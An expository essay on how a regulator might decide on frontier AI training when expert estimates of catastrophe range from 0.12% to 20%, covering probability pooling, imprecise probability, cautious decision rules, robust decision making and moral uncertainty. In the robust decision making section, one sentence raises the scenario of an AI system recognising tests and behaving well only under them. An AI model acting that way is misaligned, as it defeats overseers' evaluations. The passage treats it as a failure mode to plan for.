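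One reply is that a principle can be true even if people sometimes have good reason to doubt it. Christensen adds that the objection would also count against a principle almost nobody wants to give up. This principle says that you should drop a belief you formed after ten minutes' thought if a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion after long study. The objection applies here because a thousand experts could reject this principle too. Elga later argued that a fundamental rule about disagreement has to exempt itself, which some critics find arbitrary. Matheson (2015) answers several versions of the objection in *Are Conciliatory Views of Disagreement Self-Defeating?*, but modifies how we should understand the views. Knoks responds with a formal model of conciliatory reasoning in *Conciliatory reasoning,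 self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*.

Christensen's comparison is the most persuasive of these replies because it shows how much the objection would rule out. But it leaves some reason to doubt any exact rule, such as moving precisely halfway.

### Who counts as a peer on AI risk

Elga does not think that people must move halfway towards every clever person who disagrees with them. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Ann judges how reliable Beth is likely to be on the subject by their earlier arguments about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. She thinks Beth was wrong about most of those, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. If Ann set aside every related question on which they differ, she would have no basis for rating Beth's judgement.

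The two camps on AI are in a similar position to Ann and Beth. They disagree about how fast the world usually changes, how far to trust theoretical arguments, and what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Each can regard the other as less reliable because of those disagreements, so both could hold their ground for eight weeks without being obviously irrational. This doesn't help a regulator much, because either camp can use the same reasoning to dismiss the other.

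An outsider needs signs of expertise that can be checked without knowing the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed: how well the experts argue against their rivals, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, what interests and biases they have, and how their past predictions turned out. Past predictions are a weak sign on AI risk, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to how worried they were.

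It is also hard to say which qualifications matter. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, an essay by a doctoral researcher who studies these risks, argues that AI safety researchers know the arguments well, but that they chose the field because the subject worried them, and working in it may have biased them further. It adds that AI researchers in general are a broader group, but some of those who dismiss the danger have plainly not considered the arguments they attack. The essay's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if AI reaches human level, ranges from 0.1% to 95%.

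The essay is more helpful on what should shift an outsider's opinion, such as the view of a qualified person who has carefully considered the opposing case, especially if that person disagrees with close colleagues. A point that one side concedes to the other should also count. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the sceptics agreed that AI will probably outperform people in almost all economically relevant work by 2100. A regulator can treat that as common ground and concentrate on what the two groups still dispute.

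Often it will still be unclear which camp is more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the parties as peers in such cases, just as you would plan as if two people weighed the same if you couldn't tell which was heavier. It is then reasonable to give the two camps' estimates equal weight by default, but not necessarily those of every individual. The collaboration's organisers chose to recruit equal numbers for each side, so the even split isn't evidence of how expert opinion as a whole divides.

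### Two formulas for the middle

Even with equal weights, there is more than one way to find the middle. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a formula. *Linear pooling* takes the ordinary average:

pooled *p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + ... + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The main alternative uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

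pooled odds *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × ... × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and pooled *p* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

For 0.12% and 20%, the ordinary average is 10.06%. The odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, their product is about 0.0003, and its square root is 0.0173, which gives a probability of 1.7%. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 2.6% threshold between Proceed and Staged:

| Pooling method | Pooled *p* | Proceed | Staged | Pause |
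|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 10.06% | -10.7 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | 81.3 | 74.4 | 29.5 |

The experts, their weights and the payoffs are the same in both rows, yet the first recommends Staged and the second Proceed.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average over the geometric mean of odds (which is equivalent to averaging log odds), mainly because the ordinary average keeps probabilities consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The ordinary average gives each event a third, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The figures could be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event would rise just because the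 experts had also answered questions about the other two.

Linear pooling also preserves expected values. The regulator could calculate the value of Staged with the sceptic's estimate (79.6), then with the worried expert's (14), and average the two results. It would get 46.8, the same as in the table.

The geometric mean has a different advantage. When experts agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether the regulator pools their estimates before or after they update. Suppose both experts consider a test result three times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is not, so each should multiply their odds by three. With the geometric mean, the regulator gets 4.9% in either order. With the ordinary average, it gets 25.1% if it pools first and 21.6% if the experts update first, even though the evidence is the same.

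The two methods also treat very small probabilities differently. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.12% to one in a million, the ordinary average would barely move, while the geometric mean would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%. Someone might defend this sensitivity because such confidence requires strong evidence, but a sceptic who answered zero would bring the pooled figure to zero no matter what anyone else thought. Even a change from 0.12% to 0.3%, two probabilities few people can tell apart by introspection, would raise the geometric mean to about 2.7% and make the regulator switch to Staged.

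Whether it is better to average probabilities or log odds depends on why the experts differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which averaging probabilities is correct because one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing, and you cannot tell which expert that is. A reader of the essay replied with a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence unfold but stop at different times. The experts with more extreme forecasts have usually seen more of the evidence, and averaging log odds does better. The same reader reported that averaging log odds also does better on single yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. This evidence is relevant, but those questions have been resolved, and the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century will not be resolved for decades.

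Another reader warned that averages can mislead. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, but it would be foolish to buy a ticket on that basis. We can discard the tenth answer because we know how lotteries work, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about AI that would justify discarding either camp's estimates.

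A similar choice arises within a single person's estimate. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The mean is still the number to use in an expected-value calculation, even though it can describe a typical case poorly. If you think the right figure is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%, your chance of disaster is the mean, 10.06%.

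One mistake would also lose more than the other. If 10.06% is the right figure and the regulator proceeds because it used the geometric mean, it loses 57.5 points compared with Staged. If 1.7% is right and it chooses Staged, it loses only 6.9 points compared with Proceed. The regulator would therefore need to be about 89% confident in the lower figure for Proceed to be the better choice. Weighting the losses by confidence is itself a form of averaging, so a supporter of the geometric mean need not accept this comparison.

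The regulator can also calculate how unequal the experts' weights would have to be to change its choice. Under linear pooling, Staged is best when the worried expert gets between about 12% and 83% of the weight. Under the geometric mean, the range is about 58% to 96%.

### When experts share their evidence

Neither formula can produce a figure higher than the highest estimate or lower than the lowest. Sometimes the right answer lies outside that range.

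Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance that AI is hard to control, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each then studies some evidence and arrives at 10%, or odds of 11 to 99, so the evidence has multiplied each expert's odds by 11. If they studied independent evidence, someone who learns of both results should multiply the original odds by 11 twice, which gives 121 to 99, or 55%. If both experts read the same report, it counts only once and the answer is 10%. Either pooling formula would give 10% in both cases. In the running example, the regulator should choose Staged at 10% and Pause at 55%.

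A second expert's opinion could move the regulator to Pause even if it were not fully independent of the first. The threshold of 16.7% corresponds to odds of 0.2, which is 19.8 times the starting odds. The first expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so the second expert's evidence needs to multiply them by only a further 1.8.

Reassuring evidence adds up in the same way. If two experts start from 10% and each lowers their estimate to 5% on independent evidence, their combined evidence supports about 2.4%. The recommended option is Staged at 5% but Proceed at 2.4%.

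The calculation depends on the probability each expert started from. An expert who moved from 1% to 10% has found evidence of danger, while one who moved from 50% to 10% has found evidence of safety, but a survey that collects only final estimates records both as 10%. In the explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups gave, much of the gap between them came from their different starting points.

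Experts on AI risk share much of their evidence. They read the same papers, follow the same model releases and argue with each other, and many belong to the same social circles. Kelly notes that agreement counts for less when people have not reached it independently. The 1,321 researchers who answered the 2023 extinction question therefore supplied far fewer than 1,321 separate pieces of evidence. Published forecasts can also influence later ones. A forecaster with little to go on may start from the last tournament's median and adjust it slightly, so estimates could converge without anyone having learned anything.

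### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Some critics think governments should not rely on these estimates, however they are combined. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability can help justify a policy only if someone can explain where it came from. They consider three possible sources.

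Most risk estimates come from past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Other estimates come from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's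 estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, though a good one might otherwise be a reason to trust someone's judgement without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

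Expert estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also infinitely penalises forecasters who give zero probability to something that then happens, but barely penalises them for exaggerating a tiny risk. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the higher end of their range.

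Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026 with a new preface, in which they call current AI risk estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They still support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They want policymakers to recognise that the risk estimates, unlike most numbers policymakers see, did not come from a validated method.

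Much of this criticism is sound. The imaginary forecaster is a slightly unfair test for the regulator, because Proceed would still be the best policy if a tiny risk were exaggerated to 1%. A forecaster who never went below 5% would mislead the regulator. By the essay's scaling rule, you would need roughly 160,000 forecasts to detect that, which is still impractical when only 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers by 2025.

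Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they had to trust anyone's numbers, they would choose the forecasting specialists over the AI experts. Tournament results published since then weaken this part of their essay. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were further off on AI progress.

A larger difficulty is that a regulator that refuses to state a probability still has to choose a policy. On the running example's payoffs, if it lets companies proceed, it is acting as if the risk were below 2.6%, and if it chooses Pause, it is acting as if the risk were above 16.7%. Leaving the number out of the official report only makes the assumption harder to challenge.

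This reply does not make anyone's estimate more accurate, and the choice implies a probability only if the regulator is maximising expected value and accepts these payoffs. The regulator could be following some other rule. Narayanan and Kapoor can also say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people, not on those who want to leave them alone. That is a claim about political legitimacy, and a regulator might accept it. But people who would be harmed by an uncontrolled system could also demand a justification from the government that permitted it.

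Their own advice has the same problem. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. In the running example, Staged scores 80 and Proceed scores 100 when the risk is zero, so a regulator that required every restriction to do more good than harm at zero risk would have to choose Proceed. That requirement has the same effect as assuming a low value of *p*. Some measures outside the table, such as better computer security, may meet it, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow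 the training.

*Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* argues that a layperson may adopt the dominant view where experts largely agree, but should suspend judgement where expert opinion is in disarray, as it clearly is on AI risk. Suspending judgement about whether AI will prove controllable does not settle what an official should do, however, because companies will still be either allowed or forbidden to train their next systems.

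### A working procedure

The regulator can use the estimates without pretending that they are precise. Four steps cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Match the definitions. Combine only estimates of the same event, by the same date and under the same policy. The 0.12% and 20% share an event and a date, but they are stand-ins for *p* and not direct estimates of it.
2. Check for dependence. Ask each expert what they started from and what evidence moved them. If several rely on the same arguments, count those arguments once. If they have separate evidence, pooling may understate how far it should move the regulator.
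3. Report the range beside the pooled figure, and name the formula. In this case the range is 0.12% to 20%, the average is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.
4. See whether the choice changes within the range. If every credible estimate lay between 4% and 15%, Staged would have the highest expected value throughout and the regulator would not need to pool them at all. Between 0.12% and 20% the best policy changes twice, so the regulator should either defend the weights and formula it used or choose by a method that does not need a single probability.

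## How to choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Expert estimates of *p* run from 0.12% to 20%, so any single figure the regulator uses will depend heavily on the formula that produced it. The regulator could instead keep the whole range and look for a decision rule that can work with it. How well this works depends on why the probabilities are in doubt. The evidence may be too thin to support a precise number, it may point in two directions at once, or there may be possible outcomes that no one has thought of.

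### Why the probabilities are in doubt

Evidence about advanced AI is thin for several reasons. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point to the lack of historical data and to outside researchers' lack of access to models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers adjust billions or trillions of these numbers to fit data rather than designing a model part by part. They therefore have no blueprint from which to predict what the model will do, and its behaviour in a laboratory is a limited guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Someone with this evidence might rule out a *p* of one in a billion and still have no reason to prefer 4% to 6%.

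More evidence does not always settle the matter, because evidence can conflict. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, begins with the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays you, her and many strangers by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that night. That child's life will probably have much larger effects than your help did. But for every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness. She thinks the stories cancel out when you calculate expected value, so you can ignore them.

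Greaves's reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which you give possibilities equal credence when you have no more reason to expect one than another. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book with a cover of a single colour from a shelf. Because the cover is either red or not, the principle seems to give red a credence of one half. But if there are ten possible colours, it also seems to give red a credence of one tenth. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, even if nobody has yet stated it exactly, and that the case of the old woman clearly falls under it. Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

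In *complex* cluelessness, you have some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets avert. But saving children also changes the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The effects of this change could outweigh the direct benefit. These arguments do not cancel out the way the stories about the dictator do, because the two sides are about different things.

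The regulator could be in this position when it considers Pause. A halt would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, but it might let less careful developers in other countries take the lead. Both effects are plausible, and no symmetry between them justifies treating them as equal.

Some outcomes are missing from the calculation. A person may lack the concepts to describe a possibility, may never have thought of it, or may have thought of it once but not remember it when deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups these cases as *unawareness*.

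### What a set of probabilities can represent

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls, each either red or black, in unknown proportions. A credence of 0.5 in drawing red from either urn doesn't show that the evidence about the first is much better. *Imprecise probability* represents this difference by using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the first urn the set contains only 0.5, while for the second it might contain every value from 0 to 1. A person with conflicting evidence can include one probability for each reasonable way of weighing it.

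The regulator's set could contain every *p* from 0.12% to 20%. Each policy then has a range of expected values: -120 to 98.7 for Proceed, 14 to 79.6 for Staged, and 24 to 30 for Pause. If the regulator instead believed that *p* was equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, it would have a single overall probability of about 10% and could calculate one expected value for each policy.

Greaves takes seriously the reply that a rational person should settle on one credence, however they arrive at it, and then maximise expected value. On this view, discomfort with picking a number is no reason to refuse. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, answers that the problem is that the choice is arbitrary, since the evidence does not favour one number over many others. That is a good answer, but a milder form of the same complaint applies to using a set of probabilities. The regulator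 has to choose an upper limit for its range, and evidence that cannot separate 4% from 6% is unlikely to separate a limit of 16% from one of 17%. Under one of the cautious rules described below, the regulator would choose Staged if the limit were 16% and Pause if it were 17%.

A set of probabilities is much less useful against unawareness. Every probability in the regulator's set divides 100% between the same two columns of the table, so widening the range does not account for an outcome that has no column. The regulator could add a column for "something else", but it would not know what payoffs to enter. At *p* = 10%, Staged is 20 points ahead of Pause. Suppose the new column had a 5% probability, taken in proportion from the other two. Pause would then overtake Staged if it scored more than 380 points higher in the new column. Nobody can say whether it would, or even which policy would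 do better there.

DiGiovanni builds on this problem in an argument about people who want to do what is best for everyone affected, anywhere and at any time. In DiGiovanni's view, this aim justifies preferring one act to another only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. DiGiovanni argues that people understand the total consequences of their acts too coarsely to have such a reason. If so, impartial concern for consequences would never favour one act over another, although honesty, compassion and other values could still guide people.

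One objection is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that discovering a new effect should change what you expect of those still undiscovered. Other critics, including the philosophers Chappell and Mogensen, think some acts are so obviously better than others that an argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni doubts that people can simply see how so many consequences balance out.

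The argument has less force for a regulator responsible mainly for the next few decades. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their comparisons when they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. A bridge engineer can claim both, but a regulator of frontier AI can't claim either with much confidence. It should therefore expect its table to be missing columns, even if it rejects DiGiovanni's conclusion about the universe as a whole.

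### Rules that permit everything or nothing

Greaves describes three ways to extend expected value to a set of probabilities. Under the *liberal* rule, an option is permissible unless a single alternative has a higher expected value for every probability in the set. The regulator may choose any of its three policies, since Proceed does best at 0.12%, Staged at 10% and Pause at 20%. Under the *restrictive* rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value for any probability in the set. This rule forbids all three policies, including leaving companies alone, so the regulator could not comply with it.

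Under the *supervaluational* rule, if an option is best for some of the probabilities but not for others, it is indeterminate whether it should be chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greaves tentatively favours this view. The rule may describe the regulator's situation accurately, but it doesn't help the regulator choose.

Critics of the liberal rule usually object that it permits almost anything. Mogensen develops this objection for long-term consequences, where the range of expected values can be enormous. The objection is only partly right about the regulator's choice. A version of Staged that wasted 10 points on useless paperwork would still be impermissible, because ordinary Staged beats it at every *p*. If all the credible estimates lay between 4% and 15%, the rule would permit only Staged. The rule permits a lot here because the range is wide, and its defenders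 can say that this is honest. An official could then choose among the permitted policies on other grounds, such as public support, without pretending that the forecasts required the choice.

A series of permissible choices can still leave the regulator worse off. Suppose it begins with Staged, and a new minister switches to Pause. The next minister switches back to Staged, but the change lowers Staged's score by 1 point. The liberal rule permits both changes, because even with the lower score Staged does far better than Pause when *p* is low. The regulator ends up with a policy 1 point worse than the original for every value of *p*.

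Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, and some use it to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all the options. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes *decision-tree separability*, which says roughly that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on how you got there. A regulator that rejects this principle can commit to a policy and refuse to reverse it without new evidence. This seems reasonable for an institution, though it means that present policy depends partly on past decisions as well as on the evidence.

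### Cautious rules and mixed rules

Other rules give a definite answer. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option once the facts are known. If AI proves controllable, Pause brings 30 points and Proceed brings 100, so Pause has a regret of 70. If AI proves hard to control, Pause is the best policy and has no regret. The largest regrets are 1000 for Proceed, 250 for Staged and 70 for Pause, so minimax regret selects Pause.

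Both rules use only the payoffs and ignore the probabilities completely. The regulator can also apply the same ideas to expected values across its range of *p*, or it can average each policy's best and worst expected values:

| What the rule compares | Proceed | Staged | Pause | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | -1000 | -250 | 0 | Pause |
| Largest regret | 1000 | 250 | 70 | Pause |
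| Worst expected value | -120 | 14 | 24 | Pause |
| Largest regret in expected value | 144 | 19.1 | 68.7 | Staged |
| Average of best and worst expected value | -10.7 | 46.8 | 27.0 | Staged |

Maximin suits a decision-maker who has no idea how likely a disaster is and could never recover from one. But few people could follow a rule that would make the regulator choose Pause even if *p* were one in a billion, or if the benefits of Proceed were a thousand times larger. A more sensible, narrower version requires firm guarantees against unacceptable events and uses probabilistic assessment for other risks. Touzet and colleagues found this combination in each of the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors. They would like the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers can't yet offer strong guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand.

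Comparing the worst expected values takes some account of probability and expresses *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known chances over unknown ones. Many people would show this preference by betting on the urn with 50 balls of each colour. The main objection is that the choice depends only on the most pessimistic model. All three policies do worse as *p* rises, so only the top of the regulator's range matters. Adding a hundred experts who put *p* at 1% would change nothing, but if the highest estimate fell from 20% to 15%, the worst expected values would be -65, 30.5 and 25.5, and the regulator would switch to Staged. A defender can reply that an estimate belongs in the set only if the evidence leaves it open, so one alarming opinion is not enough. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the regulator includes the highest estimate.

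Caution also favours Pause only because Pause is harmless in the table. If a pause let less careful developers take the lead, and this lowered the value of Pause by more than 50 points in the cases where AI proves hard to control, its worst expected value would fall below that of Staged.

Regret has the advantage of counting lost benefits as well as disasters. Applied to the whole range of *p*, it favours Staged, which is never more than 19.1 points behind the best policy. But regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, *Accelerate*, under which the government pays companies to build faster. It brings 300 points if AI is controllable and loses 5000 if it is not. Neither version of the regret rule would select Accelerate, but adding it to the original table raises the largest regret of Pause from 70 to 270, because Pause now gives up the chance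 of 300 points. The largest regret of Staged remains 250, so the regulator would switch from Pause to Staged. If it used regret in expected value, it would switch from Staged to Proceed.

Choosing by regret violates *contraction consistency*, the condition that if you may choose an option from a list, you may still choose it after someone removes other options. Some dependence on the list makes sense, because what you give up depends on what you could have had. In politics this dependence is dangerous, because a lobbyist could change the result by proposing a policy that nobody would adopt. A regulator that uses regret should therefore fix its list of serious options first, then check whether the answer changes when it adds or removes one.

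Averaging the best and worst expected values lets neither the optimists nor the pessimists decide alone. With equal weights, it gives the same scores as setting *p* at 10.06%, the ordinary average of the two camps' estimates, so a regulator that gave up single probabilities because it distrusted them would be using one again. The rule also ignores every estimate between the two extremes, so it gives the same result whether most of the credible estimates are near 1% or near 15%. In its favour, it still chooses Staged when the weights are quite unequal, as linear pooling did.

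### Searching for the ways a policy fails

The rules so far are for choosing from a fixed list of policies. *Robust decision making*, which RAND uses to plan for water resources, energy and coastal resilience, is also meant to improve the list. Analysts start with a proposed policy and search for conditions in which it would fail. A *robust* policy does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

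RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. Officials, analysts and the people affected first agree on the goals, the candidate policies, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. A computer then runs each policy through many scenarios. The analysts look for clusters of scenarios in which a policy misses its goals. They then use these clusters to redesign the policy or to judge whether a change is worth its cost. The cycle repeats until the decision-makers settle on a policy.

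A small version of the regulator's problem shows how this works. The original table fixes the loss under Staged at 250 if AI is hard to control. That figure would be correct if a disaster costs 1000 points and the tests have a 75% chance of catching the problem in time. Nobody knows how good the tests will be, so the analysts let that chance vary along with *p*. The table shows how many points Staged falls behind the better of Proceed and Pause, with a zero where it is ahead of both:

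| Chance that AI is hard to control | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 75% | Tests catch 50% | Tests catch 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8 | 12.3 | 14.8 | 17.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 60 | 110 |

Suppose the officials decide that a policy fails if it falls more than 20 points behind. Staged fails in three of the sixteen scenarios. In all three, *p* is at least 10% and the tests catch the problem no more than half the time. This is more useful to the regulator than a general warning that AI is uncertain, because it shows that the tests need improving.

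One fix would be to halt training if the tests prove that weak. The regulator could measure this by planting known faults in models and counting how many the testers detect. Staged would then become the same as Pause in the two right-hand columns. This would remove the three failures but create two new ones in the top row, where halting would leave the regulator about 59 points behind Proceed.

Another repair would be to hire a second team of testers. If this raised the chance of catching the problem to at least 75% and lowered the policy's score by 5 points, the revised policy would never fall more than 17.3 points behind. In the next round, the analysts would look for ways this revised policy could fail. For example, an AI system might recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then, so both teams would miss the same problem.

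### What happens when people dispute the scenarios

AI policy has so far borrowed parts of this method. The closest application is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which proposes that governments use robust decision making to choose which capabilities they need for an AI emergency. Planners would draw up a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities each would require, much as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already does for other disasters. Everything on the list would cost far too much, so they would give priority to capabilities that are useful in many futures and to cheap protection against the most severe ones. They would also agree in advance on *signposts*, observable conditions that trigger a review of the plan.

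*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives examples of such triggers. If AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise scenarios that assume slow progress. A trigger works only if people can agree on when it has been met, and they could disagree about whether a system worked "on its own" if an engineer supervised it.

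*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses scenarios to compare how different levels of AI-related losses would affect national and global net benefits. An October 2025 RAND report examines what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. A regulator could use either approach without first settling on a value for *p*.

This can help people who disagree about the future to agree on a policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that using several models and working out solutions with the people affected can repair communication between experts, decision-makers and the public. A sceptic and a worried expert could each add their own scenarios to the regulator's analysis. If the Staged policy with a second team of testers performed well enough in both sets of scenarios, they could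 both support it while still disagreeing about *p*.

The method does not determine which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Staged passed in thirteen of the sixteen scenarios above, but this does not mean it has an 81% chance of success, because the analysts could raise that share by adding rows with *p* below 1%, without learning anything new about AI. The limit of 20 points is also a value judgement. With a limit of 10 points, Staged would fail in seven scenarios instead of three.

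In some disputes, no policy does well in every scenario. One camp may insist on a scenario in which reckless developers take the lead during a pause, and the other on a scenario in which tests miss the most dangerous failures. Protecting against either danger could make the other worse, so the regulator would have to judge which is more likely or more serious. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support decisions about trade-offs. They recommend building the scenarios first, then estimating the probability of each step and stating the uncertainty openly.

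The method also does not remove unawareness, although inviting people with different views to add scenarios should reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that we may be as clueless about which decision procedure will work well as about which act will. For familiar, short-term problems, we can use feedback to learn which procedures work. A water agency, for example, can check its plan against each dry year. An AI regulator cannot learn from repeated catastrophes, but it can check the parts of its model that it can test sooner, such as how many planted faults its testers find.

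## Whether moral doubt should change what one does

The regulator may still be unsure how much future generations matter, however many scenarios it examines. The answer can change which option is best. At *p* = 1%, for example, Proceed is best on the original payoffs, but Staged is best if future generations matter enough to make both losses ten times as large. A regulator that leans towards the original payoffs might think it should still give the larger losses some weight, but several philosophers disagree.

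*Normative externalism* is the view that what people ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on which principles they believe or how confident they are. Its defenders include Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, and Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*. On this view, a regulator facing a *p* of 1% ought to choose Staged if future generations matter that much and Proceed if they don't, whatever it believes about their importance.

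Externalists still think uncertainty about facts should affect what one does. In one of Weatherson's examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and has an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. She would be wrong to use it. Martha, by contrast, knows exactly what producing a steak does to a cow, and is almost sure that eating one is permissible. Weatherson thinks that if she is right, she does nothing wrong by ordering steak, even though tofu would be a morally safe alternative. He admits that this is unintuitive. The chance that AI proves hard to control is also uncertainty about a fact, so externalism gives the regulator no excuse to ignore it.

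### Caring about right and wrong as such

Weatherson's main argument is about Martha's motive for ordering tofu. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the example she doesn't need to, so her only reason to order tofu would be a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this motive a fetish. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning rather than because rescuing children is right.

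Weatherson compares Martha to Bruce, who can spend the evening at an art gallery or playing video games with friends. Bruce would enjoy the games more. He is almost sure that only health, happiness and friendship make a life go well, but he worries slightly that "higher" pleasures such as art count for more. It would be odd for Bruce to go to the gallery just in case his theory of well-being is wrong, and Weatherson thinks Martha's choice of tofu would be odd in the same way.

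Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that acting on moral doubt requires this motive and also denies that the motive is bad. He adds that the quality of someone's motives does not settle what they should do. This last reply seems decisive, because a man who saves a drowning child to get on television has a poor motive but still ought to save the child.

The argument is also weaker when applied to public decisions, because Weatherson accepts that a good person can be moved by the risk that an act is cowardly or takes unfair advantage of others. An official who worries that a policy might be unfair to people not yet born is worrying about fairness, so this motive is not a fetish even by Weatherson's standard.

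Public office also makes a difference. The philosopher D. Moller imagines the dean of a medical school choosing between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A is a moral catastrophe. The dean picks A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Weatherson agrees that this looks bad, but he thinks the dean is doing his job badly, since the head of an institution has a duty to reflect its views as well as his own. The committee may also know facts that the dean does not. Both points apply to regulators, so even an externalist can hold that a regulator should listen to moral objections it does not share.

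### Whether moral ignorance is an excuse

Harman argues from cases of blame that what people ought to do does not depend on their moral beliefs. Anne gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to believe is a cure, and she is not to blame for poisoning him. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. Harman thinks Max is fully to blame, even if he has thought about morality as much as most people and has listened to his critics. But if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, Max would have acted as he ought and would be as blameless as Anne.

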